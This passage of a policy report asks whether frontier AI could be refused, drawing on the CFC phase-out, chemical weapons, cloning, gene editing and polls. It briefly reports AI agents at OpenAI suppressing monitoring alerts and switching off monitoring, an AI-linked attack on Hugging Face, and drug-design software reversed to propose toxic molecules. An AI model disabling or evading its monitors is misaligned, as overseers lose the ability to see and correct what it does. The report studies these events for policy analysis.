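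Even a traceable catastrophe would deter builders less than its size suggests, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. At their present valuations, Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle pay for the damage that Amodei describes. Neither could pay for the deaths of millions of people, and if everyone died, there would be no court to make them pay. Once the harm exceeds what a company can pay, aH stops rising, even if investigators trace the harm perfectly.

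Catastrophic harm from AI therefore does not meet the condition. Frontier AI as a whole partly meets it because of the intrusions, but those are not the harm that would justify a permanent refusal.

### Whether a smaller accident would lead to lasting restraint

Some people expect a smaller accident to supply the missing evidence before a catastrophe, an expectation with some basis in arithmetic. If smaller accidents occur nine times as often as catastrophes, and both happen at random, there is a 90% chance that a smaller one comes first. On average, nine would precede the first catastrophe.

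The calculation assumes that both kinds of accident arise in the same way and that people notice the smaller ones. More capable systems may be better at avoiding notice, so warnings could become rarer as the danger grows. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

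OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and politicians reacted quickly. Two days after the company identified its models, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful AI systems to slow down or shut down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members from both parties have since started a caucus to assess AI incidents as they happen. Several companies paused some of their work, and Australia is preparing its law. These responses followed incidents that killed nobody, so a deadly one might prompt much stronger action.

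Most of the proposed rules would regulate AI development without stopping it. The bills that Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes would mainly require reporting, audits and safety tests, or make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. The FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors in both parties, would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work if a catastrophic risk were imminent. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a refusal. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

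That bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto them, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January 2027. Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects enough support for narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports.

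Laws written after an accident can also miss it. The shutdown bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the accident that prompted it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). After the 1924 refinery deaths, the makers of leaded petrol corrected the immediate fault and went on selling the fuel for decades. OpenAI has likewise promised more isolated test environments and better monitoring. If these work, the public will see fewer accidents, whether or not the models have become safer.

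People also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Amodei saw the July attack as a reason to slow down. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company attacked, concluded that AI safety needs open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders. AI Impacts makes a similar point about Chernobyl, which was a strong argument for better reactor design, though much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. The author thinks such reactions are hard to predict or steer.

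The COVID-19 pandemic was a far larger shock than any AI incident, but it has led to little lasting restraint on risky virus research. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, so nobody has been able to establish who, if anyone, was responsible for the deaths. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in American funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful, but the next president could easily cancel that order. A large harm that nobody can trace may do less to bring about a refusal than a small harm whose source is known.

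An AI accident would be most likely to produce lasting restraint if it killed people, if investigators quickly traced it to one developer, and if better test security could not plausibly have prevented it. Even then, the restraint might be limited to some countries. AI Impacts notes that norms about nuclear power are local, and that building reactors is much more acceptable in France than in Italy. Italy could avoid most of the risk it feared by refusing reactors on its own, but a country could not avoid most of the risk from frontier AI that way.

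## Whether something else can do the job

A good substitute raises s in the earlier inequality, so refusing the technology means giving up less. It can also change who wants a ban, because the companies that sell the old product may be best able to sell the substitute.

### Why a producer might ask for a ban

Suppose a company sells 100 million canisters of a chemical a year at $1 each and makes 5 cents on each, or $5 million in all. It could also make a safer chemical that costs $5 a canister to make and would sell for $6. If it switches alone, customers buy the old chemical from its rivals and it earns nothing. If every producer has to stop selling the old chemical, customers can't do that, and the company earns $40 million even if the higher price cuts its sales to 40 million canisters.

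The company should therefore oppose a ban that applies only to it and support one that applies to everybody. Its customers may not object much. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of the old chemical, a replacement that costs six times as much adds $10 to the price.

The argument depends on two conditions, both of which CFCs met. The company must expect to be better than its rivals at making the substitute, and buyers must spend little on the ingredient.

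### CFCs before the treaty

CFCs were a safer substitute for the gases in early refrigerators, which were poisonous or flammable. In 1928 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley found a cheap CFC that was neither. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners and spray cans, to blow foam for insulation, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Its main European rivals were ICI in Britain and Atochem in France.

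In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

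DuPont called for more research and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. Shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half before the government acted. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, and CFC production for aerosols fell by almost 95%, at little cost (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). Manufacturers could already use other gases or a simple pump.

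CFCs had no such easy replacement in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and Americans went on using them there. The chemical, the harm and the country were the same in both cases, so the contrast is good evidence that the substitute made the difference.

American producers also learned from the aerosol ban that stopping alone would lose them business. The ban lost them an estimated 20% of the world market, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for sprays.

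### DuPont's change of position

By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs, all of them too toxic or too expensive. The company dropped the research in the early 1980s, when official estimates of ozone loss fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

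In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses under almost any assumptions. That September the company announced its support for international limits on CFCs.

DuPont's executives said they had followed the science, and the timing is consistent with that. The company had argued that ozone would decline slowly enough to leave time for research, and the Antarctic findings undermined that argument. But DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity, and it expected their replacements to sell for five to ten times the price in a market with few competitors. It also expected strict American rules in any case, and a treaty would bind European producers too. Maxwell and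 Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for such coalitions of environmentalists and companies that stand to profit.

Accounts differ on how far DuPont had moved toward supporting cuts by the time of the treaty. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for deeper cuts than negotiators had planned. Maxwell and Briscoe say it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and still argued in 1987 that the science justified limiting production but not reducing it immediately. DuPont did not announce a complete phase-out until March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

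Even then, DuPont had replacements for only some uses, such as foam packaging and cleaning solvents. The company warned that people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes (Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers that American factories made the year before contained CFCs, and their manufacturers were relying on DuPont to find a new refrigerant (Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*).

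### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Richer members agreed to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed in London to end it by 2000, and later brought the date forward.

Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed not to trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so those countries lost more trade each time another country joined. Members limited consumption as well as production, which stopped them from replacing the CFCs they made at home with imports.

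Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage, and many had a growing demand for refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. China and India still did not join until the London meeting set up a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

Every member of the United Nations has now joined the Montreal Protocol. By 2018 the treaty had ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

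Some producers did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Foam makers there had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper, so producers were still tempted to cheat where the substitute cost more. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

Some of the first substitutes still damaged ozone, though far less, and members later agreed to phase them out too. Their successors, hydrofluorocarbons, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to cut them. DuPont's plans went partly wrong because electronics firms learned to wash circuit boards with water, or to do without cleaning, and never bought the new solvent.

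### Whether the substitutes came first

If the substitutes were ready before 1987, the treaty only confirmed a change that was going to happen anyway, and it offers little hope of refusing technologies that have no substitute. If the treaty led to the substitutes, governments can bring about a missing substitute by deciding to refuse a technology.

Sunstein supports the first view, attributing the industry's shift in 1986 partly to significant progress on safe substitutes. Some Europeans suspected at the time that American companies had secretly finished developing them.

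The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025) argues for the second view in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*. In an earlier version, Dugoua compared research on molecules that could replace CFCs with research on molecules that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. General trends in chemistry would affect both groups, so the comparison removes them. After governments signed the agreement, patents on the CFC substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the other molecules.

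This is strong evidence that research surged, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the surge. The Antarctic discovery, the threat of American regulation and DuPont's change of position all came in the two years before the signing, and any of them could have led chemists to resume their research. Patents also measure effort, which may have gone into chemicals that DuPont had already identified.

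The two accounts can both be true if "ready" has a different meaning in each. Chemists knew of promising molecules by about 1980, but nobody had tested them fully for toxicity, built factories to make them in bulk, or designed compressors to use them. In 1986 the industry thought this work would take about five years. Companies had no reason to pay for it until they expected their customers to lose the cheaper option.

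Scott Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) describes how phase-outs and the search for alternatives then reinforced each other. Once a panel of industry experts identified an alternative for some use, members could phase out the old chemical for that use. Companies that expected further phase-outs had a reason to look for more alternatives.

By this report's criteria, CFCs only partly met the substitute condition in 1987, because the replacements were not ready and were much more expensive. They fully met it within about a decade. A refusal can therefore begin while a plausible substitute is still some years from the market.

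### Carbon dioxide and the Kyoto Protocol

Ten years after Montreal, governments tried to limit greenhouse gases in a similar way. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, richer countries agreed to cut their emissions by about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States, which had led the effort on ozone, refused to ratify it. Sunstein attributes the difference to what Americans expected to gain and lose.

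| Expected effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if all members comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Cost | 21 | 325 |

On these figures, each dollar that Americans spent under Montreal would return about $170, and each dollar under Kyoto about 4 cents. The United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if no other country had done so. The Montreal benefits come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and gave distant years considerable weight. The Kyoto figures come from economists, who had fewer benefits to count because the treaty would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100. A method that gave more weight to future harm would narrow the gap, though probably not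 close it. Sunstein endorses neither estimate and claims only that American politicians saw the two treaties in roughly this way.

The costs differed mainly because fossil fuels lacked a substitute. A refrigerator maker could replace one fluid with another, but in 1997 nothing could replace coal, oil and gas in power stations, cars, steelworks and farms at a similar price. The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) thinks Sunstein gives too little weight to how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, a criticism that strengthens the point about substitutes.

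Barrett puts more weight on how the treaties were designed. *Environment and Statecraft* argues that because no world government can make a sovereign state keep its word, a treaty has to make it in each state's interest to cooperate. In Barrett (2008), *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, he argues that a climate treaty has to attract nearly all the countries that matter, give them a reason to comply, and require large cuts, all at the same time. Kyoto's negotiators could do better on one of these only by doing worse on another. When the United States left, the others relaxed the limits for Japan and Canada to keep them in. Canada still overshot its target by about 30% and later withdrew without penalty.

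Trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's would have been hard to apply to carbon dioxide. Customs officers can test a canister for CFCs, but they cannot tell from a steel beam how much carbon dioxide its maker released.

Barrett's account is hard to separate from the explanation based on substitutes, because the two treaties differed in both respects. The American threat to stop trading in CFCs was credible partly because the United States could do without them. A threat to stop trading with every large user of coal would have been far more expensive for the country making it.

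### Keeping the AI that already exists

Customers want frontier AI to do work for them, patients want it to lead to treatments, developers want to profit from it, and governments want it to bring growth and an advantage over their rivals. A substitute can satisfy some of these groups but not others.

The easiest substitute for more capable AI models is the models companies already sell. If developers stopped making more capable ones, customers could keep using the current models and find new uses for them. Past technologies suggest that this would bring much further benefit. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and the economic historian Paul David found that they took another two decades to reach half. Factories gained most once their owners rebuilt them around the new motors.

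Existing models would therefore still provide nearly all of the benefit customers get today, and an unknown but probably large part of what they would get over the next decade. Customers would lose whatever only better models can do, which may include the medical advances that Amodei predicts.

Developers would do worse than their customers under a freeze. Rivals and open-weight models have usually matched a leading model within about a year, so several companies would soon be selling much the same thing and cutting prices. DuPont wanted to escape that kind of commodity market, and it expected to gain from its substitute because few others could make it.

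Some AI companies might still gain from a freeze on training new models. Developers spend a large part of their revenue on training the next model, mostly because their rivals are doing so. A freeze that bound all of them would end that expense, and their profits might rise for a year or two. Companies that build software on other people's models would gain for longer, and chip makers would still sell the hardware that runs current models. These companies could form a coalition like the one behind the Montreal Protocol, but investors have valued the leading developers on the expectation of growth, so the developers' shareholders would probably oppose a freeze.

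It is also easy to turn existing models into the technology being refused. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, give it better software tools or run many copies at once, and the model can write much of the code for its successor. Existing models can do harm too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Narrow systems

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists had worked out fewer than 200,000 shapes by experiment in half a century, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training AlphaFold took roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other narrow models forecast the weather or read medical scans.

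Such systems could keep a good share of AI's scientific benefit, particularly in fields with large, well-organized datasets. They would do less for medicine as a whole, because most of the time and money in drug development goes to clinical trials. They would replace very little of what developers now sell, since customers pay mainly for programming and office work, which draw on general knowledge.

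A protein model is a poor starting point for a general agent. It has learned nothing about language, computers or people, and more protein data would not change that. But a narrow system can be dangerous within its own field. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the setting that steered their drug-design software away from toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX.

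### Tools without full autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes a wider class of substitutes. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers could keep making systems that are strong in only one or two of these. AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers questions may be intelligent and general, but it leaves any action to people.

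Aguirre thinks that such tools could deliver most of what people want from AI. This is plausible for advice, teaching and research, where a person wants to stay involved. It is less plausible for the business developers are now building. Companies buy coding agents because the agents work for long stretches without help. A tool that stops for approval at each step saves less labour, and the customer has to pay someone to approve.

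The essayist Gwern Branwen made a stronger version of this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents learn faster and give better answers than tools, as well as being better at acting, because they can choose which experiment to run, which page to read or which calculation to do next. If so, choosing a tool over an agent means giving up some intelligence as well as autonomy. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful in 2019. He expected that many services, each with a limited task, could together do what people want from a single general agent.

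Turning a general tool into an agent can take little more than a program that passes the model a goal, carries out each step it suggests, reports the result and asks for the next step. A programmer published one such program, AutoGPT, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It often got stuck, and agents became reliable only after developers trained models for long tasks. A general tool without that training falls short of a capable agent, but anyone with its weights and enough compute could add the training. Narrow tools carry much less of this risk.

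### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern machine learning, and his colleagues propose a general AI system designed to have no goals. One part of this "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain the data it has seen, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Present models learn to imitate and please people, and the group thinks this is how they pick up deception and a drive to preserve themselves. A system that only estimates what is true would have no reason to mislead anyone.

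The group suggests using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research and to act as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and block it if the chance was too high.

The guardrail would need to be extremely accurate about very small probabilities. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 important actions a day and the guardrail allows anything with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If every action came close to that limit, serious harm would occur about every ten days. To reduce that to once in ten years, the limit would have to be about 1 in 3.65 million. This is a worst case, since most actions would be far safer than the limit. A guardrail also makes agents safer to use, so in that role Scientist AI complements the technology that campaigners want to refuse and gives companies a reason to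 build more of it.

If it worked, Scientist AI could keep much of the scientific benefit and perhaps most of the value of expert advice, but it would not save the labour that agents save by acting for themselves. Someone could also turn it into an agent with the same kind of program that did this to GPT-4, which would ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. To prevent this, its makers would have to guard its weights and refuse such questions. The system would also greatly help anyone designing an agent.

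Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to build such a system. It started with about $30 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every four hours in the third quarter of 2026. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that the work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. He has an obvious interest in the project, and LawZero has not publicly demonstrated a system that can do the work of a frontier model. In 1986 DuPont had known molecules, a rough schedule and a price, whereas Scientist AI has a design but no schedule or price.

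### An advantage over a rival

None of these substitutes gives a government a lead over its rivals, which may be what it wants most. Refrigerators in one country work just as well if its rival has them too, but a military lead disappears as soon as the rival has the same technology, so a substitute open to both sides cannot provide one.

Suppose a government values frontier AI at b = 10, of which 4 comes from products and services and 6 from its lead over a rival. If another tool provides three-quarters of the value of the products and services, then s = 3, and the government still loses 7 by refusing frontier AI. Even a tool that replaced them completely would give only s = 4, so the government would still lose the 6 that comes from its lead.

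Part of the 6 is fear that the rival will get there first. The government would lose that fear if it could be sure the rival had stopped, just as American promises of protection made it easier for allies to do without nuclear weapons. The rest is the hope of dominating the rival, which reassurance does not replace.

Developing more advanced AI first may be worth less than governments believe. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries have gained lasting economic power more by spreading a general technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. The United States overtook Britain partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. If AI follows that pattern, a government could pursue much of its economic lead by getting existing models into more workplaces, and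 could keep doing so during a freeze. The argument is weaker for capabilities that could decide a conflict quickly, such as a cyberattack that nobody can defend against. It would also fail if recursive self-improvement let the first country to achieve it pull away from the others.

Frontier AI partly meets the condition that something else can do the job. Existing models and narrow systems already cover many civilian uses, even for the governments with the most to gain, but the more ambitious substitutes are not ready. For strategic advantage alone, frontier AI has no substitute.

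## Whether building it is thought shameful

An actor may refuse a technology because using it would be shameful, even if the actor could gain a great deal from it and has no substitute. The loss t in the earlier inequality represents that shame. Unlike a fine, shame doesn't have to be enforced by inspectors or courts, although it most affects people who care what others think of them.

### How a taboo works

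Some governments ban a technology because they expect to lose more than they gain by using it, and they reconsider when that calculation changes, as Finland did with mines. People who observe a taboo think the act is wrong whatever the outcome. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) distinguished these two kinds of reasoning in participants' written views on uses of AI. It sorted them into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an act as right or wrong in itself.

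The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues (2000) found that people disapprove of others for even considering breaking such rules. Volunteers read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a million dollars to save a dying boy and keeping the money for the hospital's other needs. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy.

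A taboo reduces the number of people willing to do the work. If 95% of qualified people refuse, a field with 200 specialists is left with ten, probably scattered across several countries. A field with 20,000 still has a thousand, enough to staff several laboratories. Refusal by scientists therefore matters most in small, young fields.

When building a technology is thought shameful, people lose standing for working on it or even proposing it. AI Impacts notes that a chief executive or public official would risk their reputation just by suggesting a nuclear plant that ignored safety standards. When proposing an idea carries that risk, planners stop preparing for it. Nobody improves the technology either, so the gain from breaking the taboo stays small.

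Taboos form most easily around acts that few people perform yet and that resemble something already condemned. They weaken when the feared harm fails to appear or when somebody respected breaks them. Climate scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts.

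Offenders' behavior is a rough test of whether a taboo exists. A government that breaks a taboo tends to hide or deny it, while one that abandons a ban it adopted out of calculation usually explains its reasons, as the Baltic states did.

### Chemical weapons

In 1899, before gas shells were common, delegates at The Hague agreed not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops at Ypres got around the wording by opening cylinders of chlorine and letting the wind carry it into the French lines. Both sides then used gas until the end of the war. It killed about 90,000 soldiers, roughly 1% of the war's military deaths, and injured about a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, though many countries that joined reserved the right to use it if attacked with it.

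In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that the taboo on gas owes much to historical accident. He thinks neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness explains why it became taboo when high explosive did not. Shells tore men apart and killed far more of them. In his account, the Hague delegates had singled out gas before armies were used to it, and they could draw on an ancient contempt for poison. Politicians between the wars kept treating gas as a special threat, and abstaining from it became a mark of a civilised nation. That idea also made gas seem more permissible against peoples whom Europeans did not consider civilised. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36.

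The rival explanation is that gas had little military value. The wind could turn, masks protected trained troops, and an attacking army had to cross the ground it had contaminated. Scharre and Lamberth attribute wartime restraint to fear of reprisal rather than international condemnation.

The Second World War mostly supports the view that fear of retaliation and doubts about gas's military value, rather than shame, kept states from using it. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, and never used it in battle. Its leaders murdered millions of people in gas chambers, so moral aversion cannot explain their restraint. They suspected, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents too. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind, but made no large-scale use of it against the Americans, who could. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his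 military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany "in cold blood". The chiefs advised against such attacks because gas would not be decisive and Germany would retaliate.

American restraint against Japan fits the taboo better. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against a gas attack, and its soldiers on Iwo Jima fought from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been effective. President Roosevelt, who had said publicly that civilised opinion had outlawed such weapons, reportedly rejected a proposal to use them there. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. American planners also worried about reprisals elsewhere, so the taboo may not have been the only reason for restraint.

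The two explanations are also hard to separate. Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, found in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that armies' own traditions explained much of the restraint. Officers who disliked gas had neglected it between the wars, so their armies were poorly prepared to use it. A taboo can cause that kind of neglect, which then makes the weapon seem to have little military value.

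The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and holding the weapons as well as using them. It has 193 members, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that members had declared. Syria had not joined when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The American government counted more than 1,400 dead, and other estimates are much lower. Syria then joined under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces went on using chlorine, and in 2017 they used sarin again. President Assad's government denied these attacks until it fell in December 2024.

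Other governments have broken the rule since. Britain accuses Russian agents of using the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018. In 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian troops were widely using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches. Russia denies both accusations.

The denials suggest that these governments still expect to be shamed, yet they used the weapons against people who could not retaliate in kind. Chemical weapons meet the condition of a strong taboo, since nearly all officers, chemists and rival governments treat their use as disgraceful. But the taboo has been a weak restraint except where governments also feared reprisal or doubted the weapons' value.

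### Human cloning

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. Many countries later banned human cloning, but the United States has never passed a federal ban. Scientists have since cloned dogs and horses, and a Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys in 2018. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no evidence.

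Little shame was needed to stop people from cloning children, because cloning offers parents little and endangers the child. The team that made Dolly produced one living lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. The Chinese team that cloned macaques placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two surviving infants. Most people who cannot conceive have easier ways to have a child.

Public disapproval doesn't stop a trade if the sellers, their staff and their customers feel no shame. In a Gallup survey of 1,001 adults between 1 and 17 May 2026 (Catholic World Report, *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*, 2026), 27% of Americans called cloning animals morally acceptable, down from a high of 40% in 2018 (FaithTalk 590, *Moral Acceptance of Birth Control, Gambling Drops Sharply in New Gallup Poll*, 2026). Companies still clone pets and horses for tens of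 thousands of dollars each. Cloning people does meet the condition of being thought shameful, because biologists themselves condemn it.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to resist HIV. He had broken the rule against such editing and expected praise. In an online video, he recalled the panic over the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

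More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment within days, and his university dismissed him. Sperm washing could already protect the children of HIV-positive fathers, so editing exposed the twins to risks for little benefit. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime. No scientist has credibly reported the birth of another gene-edited baby, apart from a third child from He's experiment.

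The restraint is already under strain. In May 2025 three professional bodies, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium, but the same year investors backed new companies working towards edited children. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, says it wants to prevent inherited disease. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI, and says it will not go ahead unless research shows that editing is safe.

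The professional bodies and the companies disagree about timing more than principle. A ten-year moratorium on the ground that editing isn't safe yet leaves open that it could become safe. Heritable editing therefore only partly meets the condition. Most geneticists feel strong shame about it, but some investors and founders no longer do.

### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm in a laboratory dish and places the embryo in the womb. In 1971 the Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who were developing it in Britain. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that nobody could ethically risk producing a damaged child, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, warned Edwards that he would have to accept infanticide. Religious critics objected that children should come from the union of husband and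 wife.

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born healthy on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll the next month, 60% of Americans supported the procedure and 28% opposed it. Robert Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010 for developing IVF, and more than 12 million children have been born through it. The Catholic Church still condemns IVF.

Scientific objections to IVF rested mostly on a forecast that the children would be damaged, and the birth of healthy children refuted it. The Church objected to the act itself, so healthy births could not answer its objection, but it persuaded few people outside the Church. IVF also had sympathetic beneficiaries, couples who could not otherwise have a child of their own, and two determined researchers with private money were enough to test the forecast. Gene editing could become accepted in the same way if one of the new companies produces healthy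 children.

### What Americans object to

Most opposition to AI is also based on a forecast. American polls taken in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and after AI companies called for a slowdown, show broad unease. Only the last poll in the table, from early 2025, included a question about morality.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What people were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 25% about right, 8% too slowly |
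| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% opposed |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026, adults | Is AI good or bad for society? And for you? | Society: 57% bad, 42% good. You: 49% bad, 50% good |
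| Verasight | 28 February–6 March 2025, 1,000 adults | How moral is AI, from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral)? | 36% below the midpoint, 39% at it, 25% above |

Labow (2026) reports the AP-NORC results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and The Straits Times reports the Reuters/Ipsos results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults, taken on 16–18 September and reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Together these polls show demand for slowing AI development and very little for refusing AI altogether.

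Superintelligence meets more resistance. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, described it to voters as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including science, strategy and persuasion. Of those voters, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The opposition may well come from that fear, and if so, it would shrink if developers convinced people that they could control the system. The opposition is also weaker than public disapproval of animal cloning, which is a legal business.

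People also keep using what they call harmful. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the ABC poll in the table, in which more people thought AI was bad for society than thought it was bad for them. Someone who uses AI every day and wishes the country had less of it is like a commuter who complains about traffic. Moral ratings are lukewarm too. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports that only 8% called AI extremely immoral, though that poll predates the 2026 break-ins and a repeat might find a higher share.

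Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls can support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its call to prohibit superintelligence, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to build superintelligence. Fortune (2025) reports that 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development of advanced AI, but people can oppose unregulated development without opposing a race. In the same poll, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was provably safe, a condition few people would reject for any technology. To find a taboo, a pollster would have to ask whether building superintelligence would be wrong even if it were safe.

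### Statements, campaigns and churches

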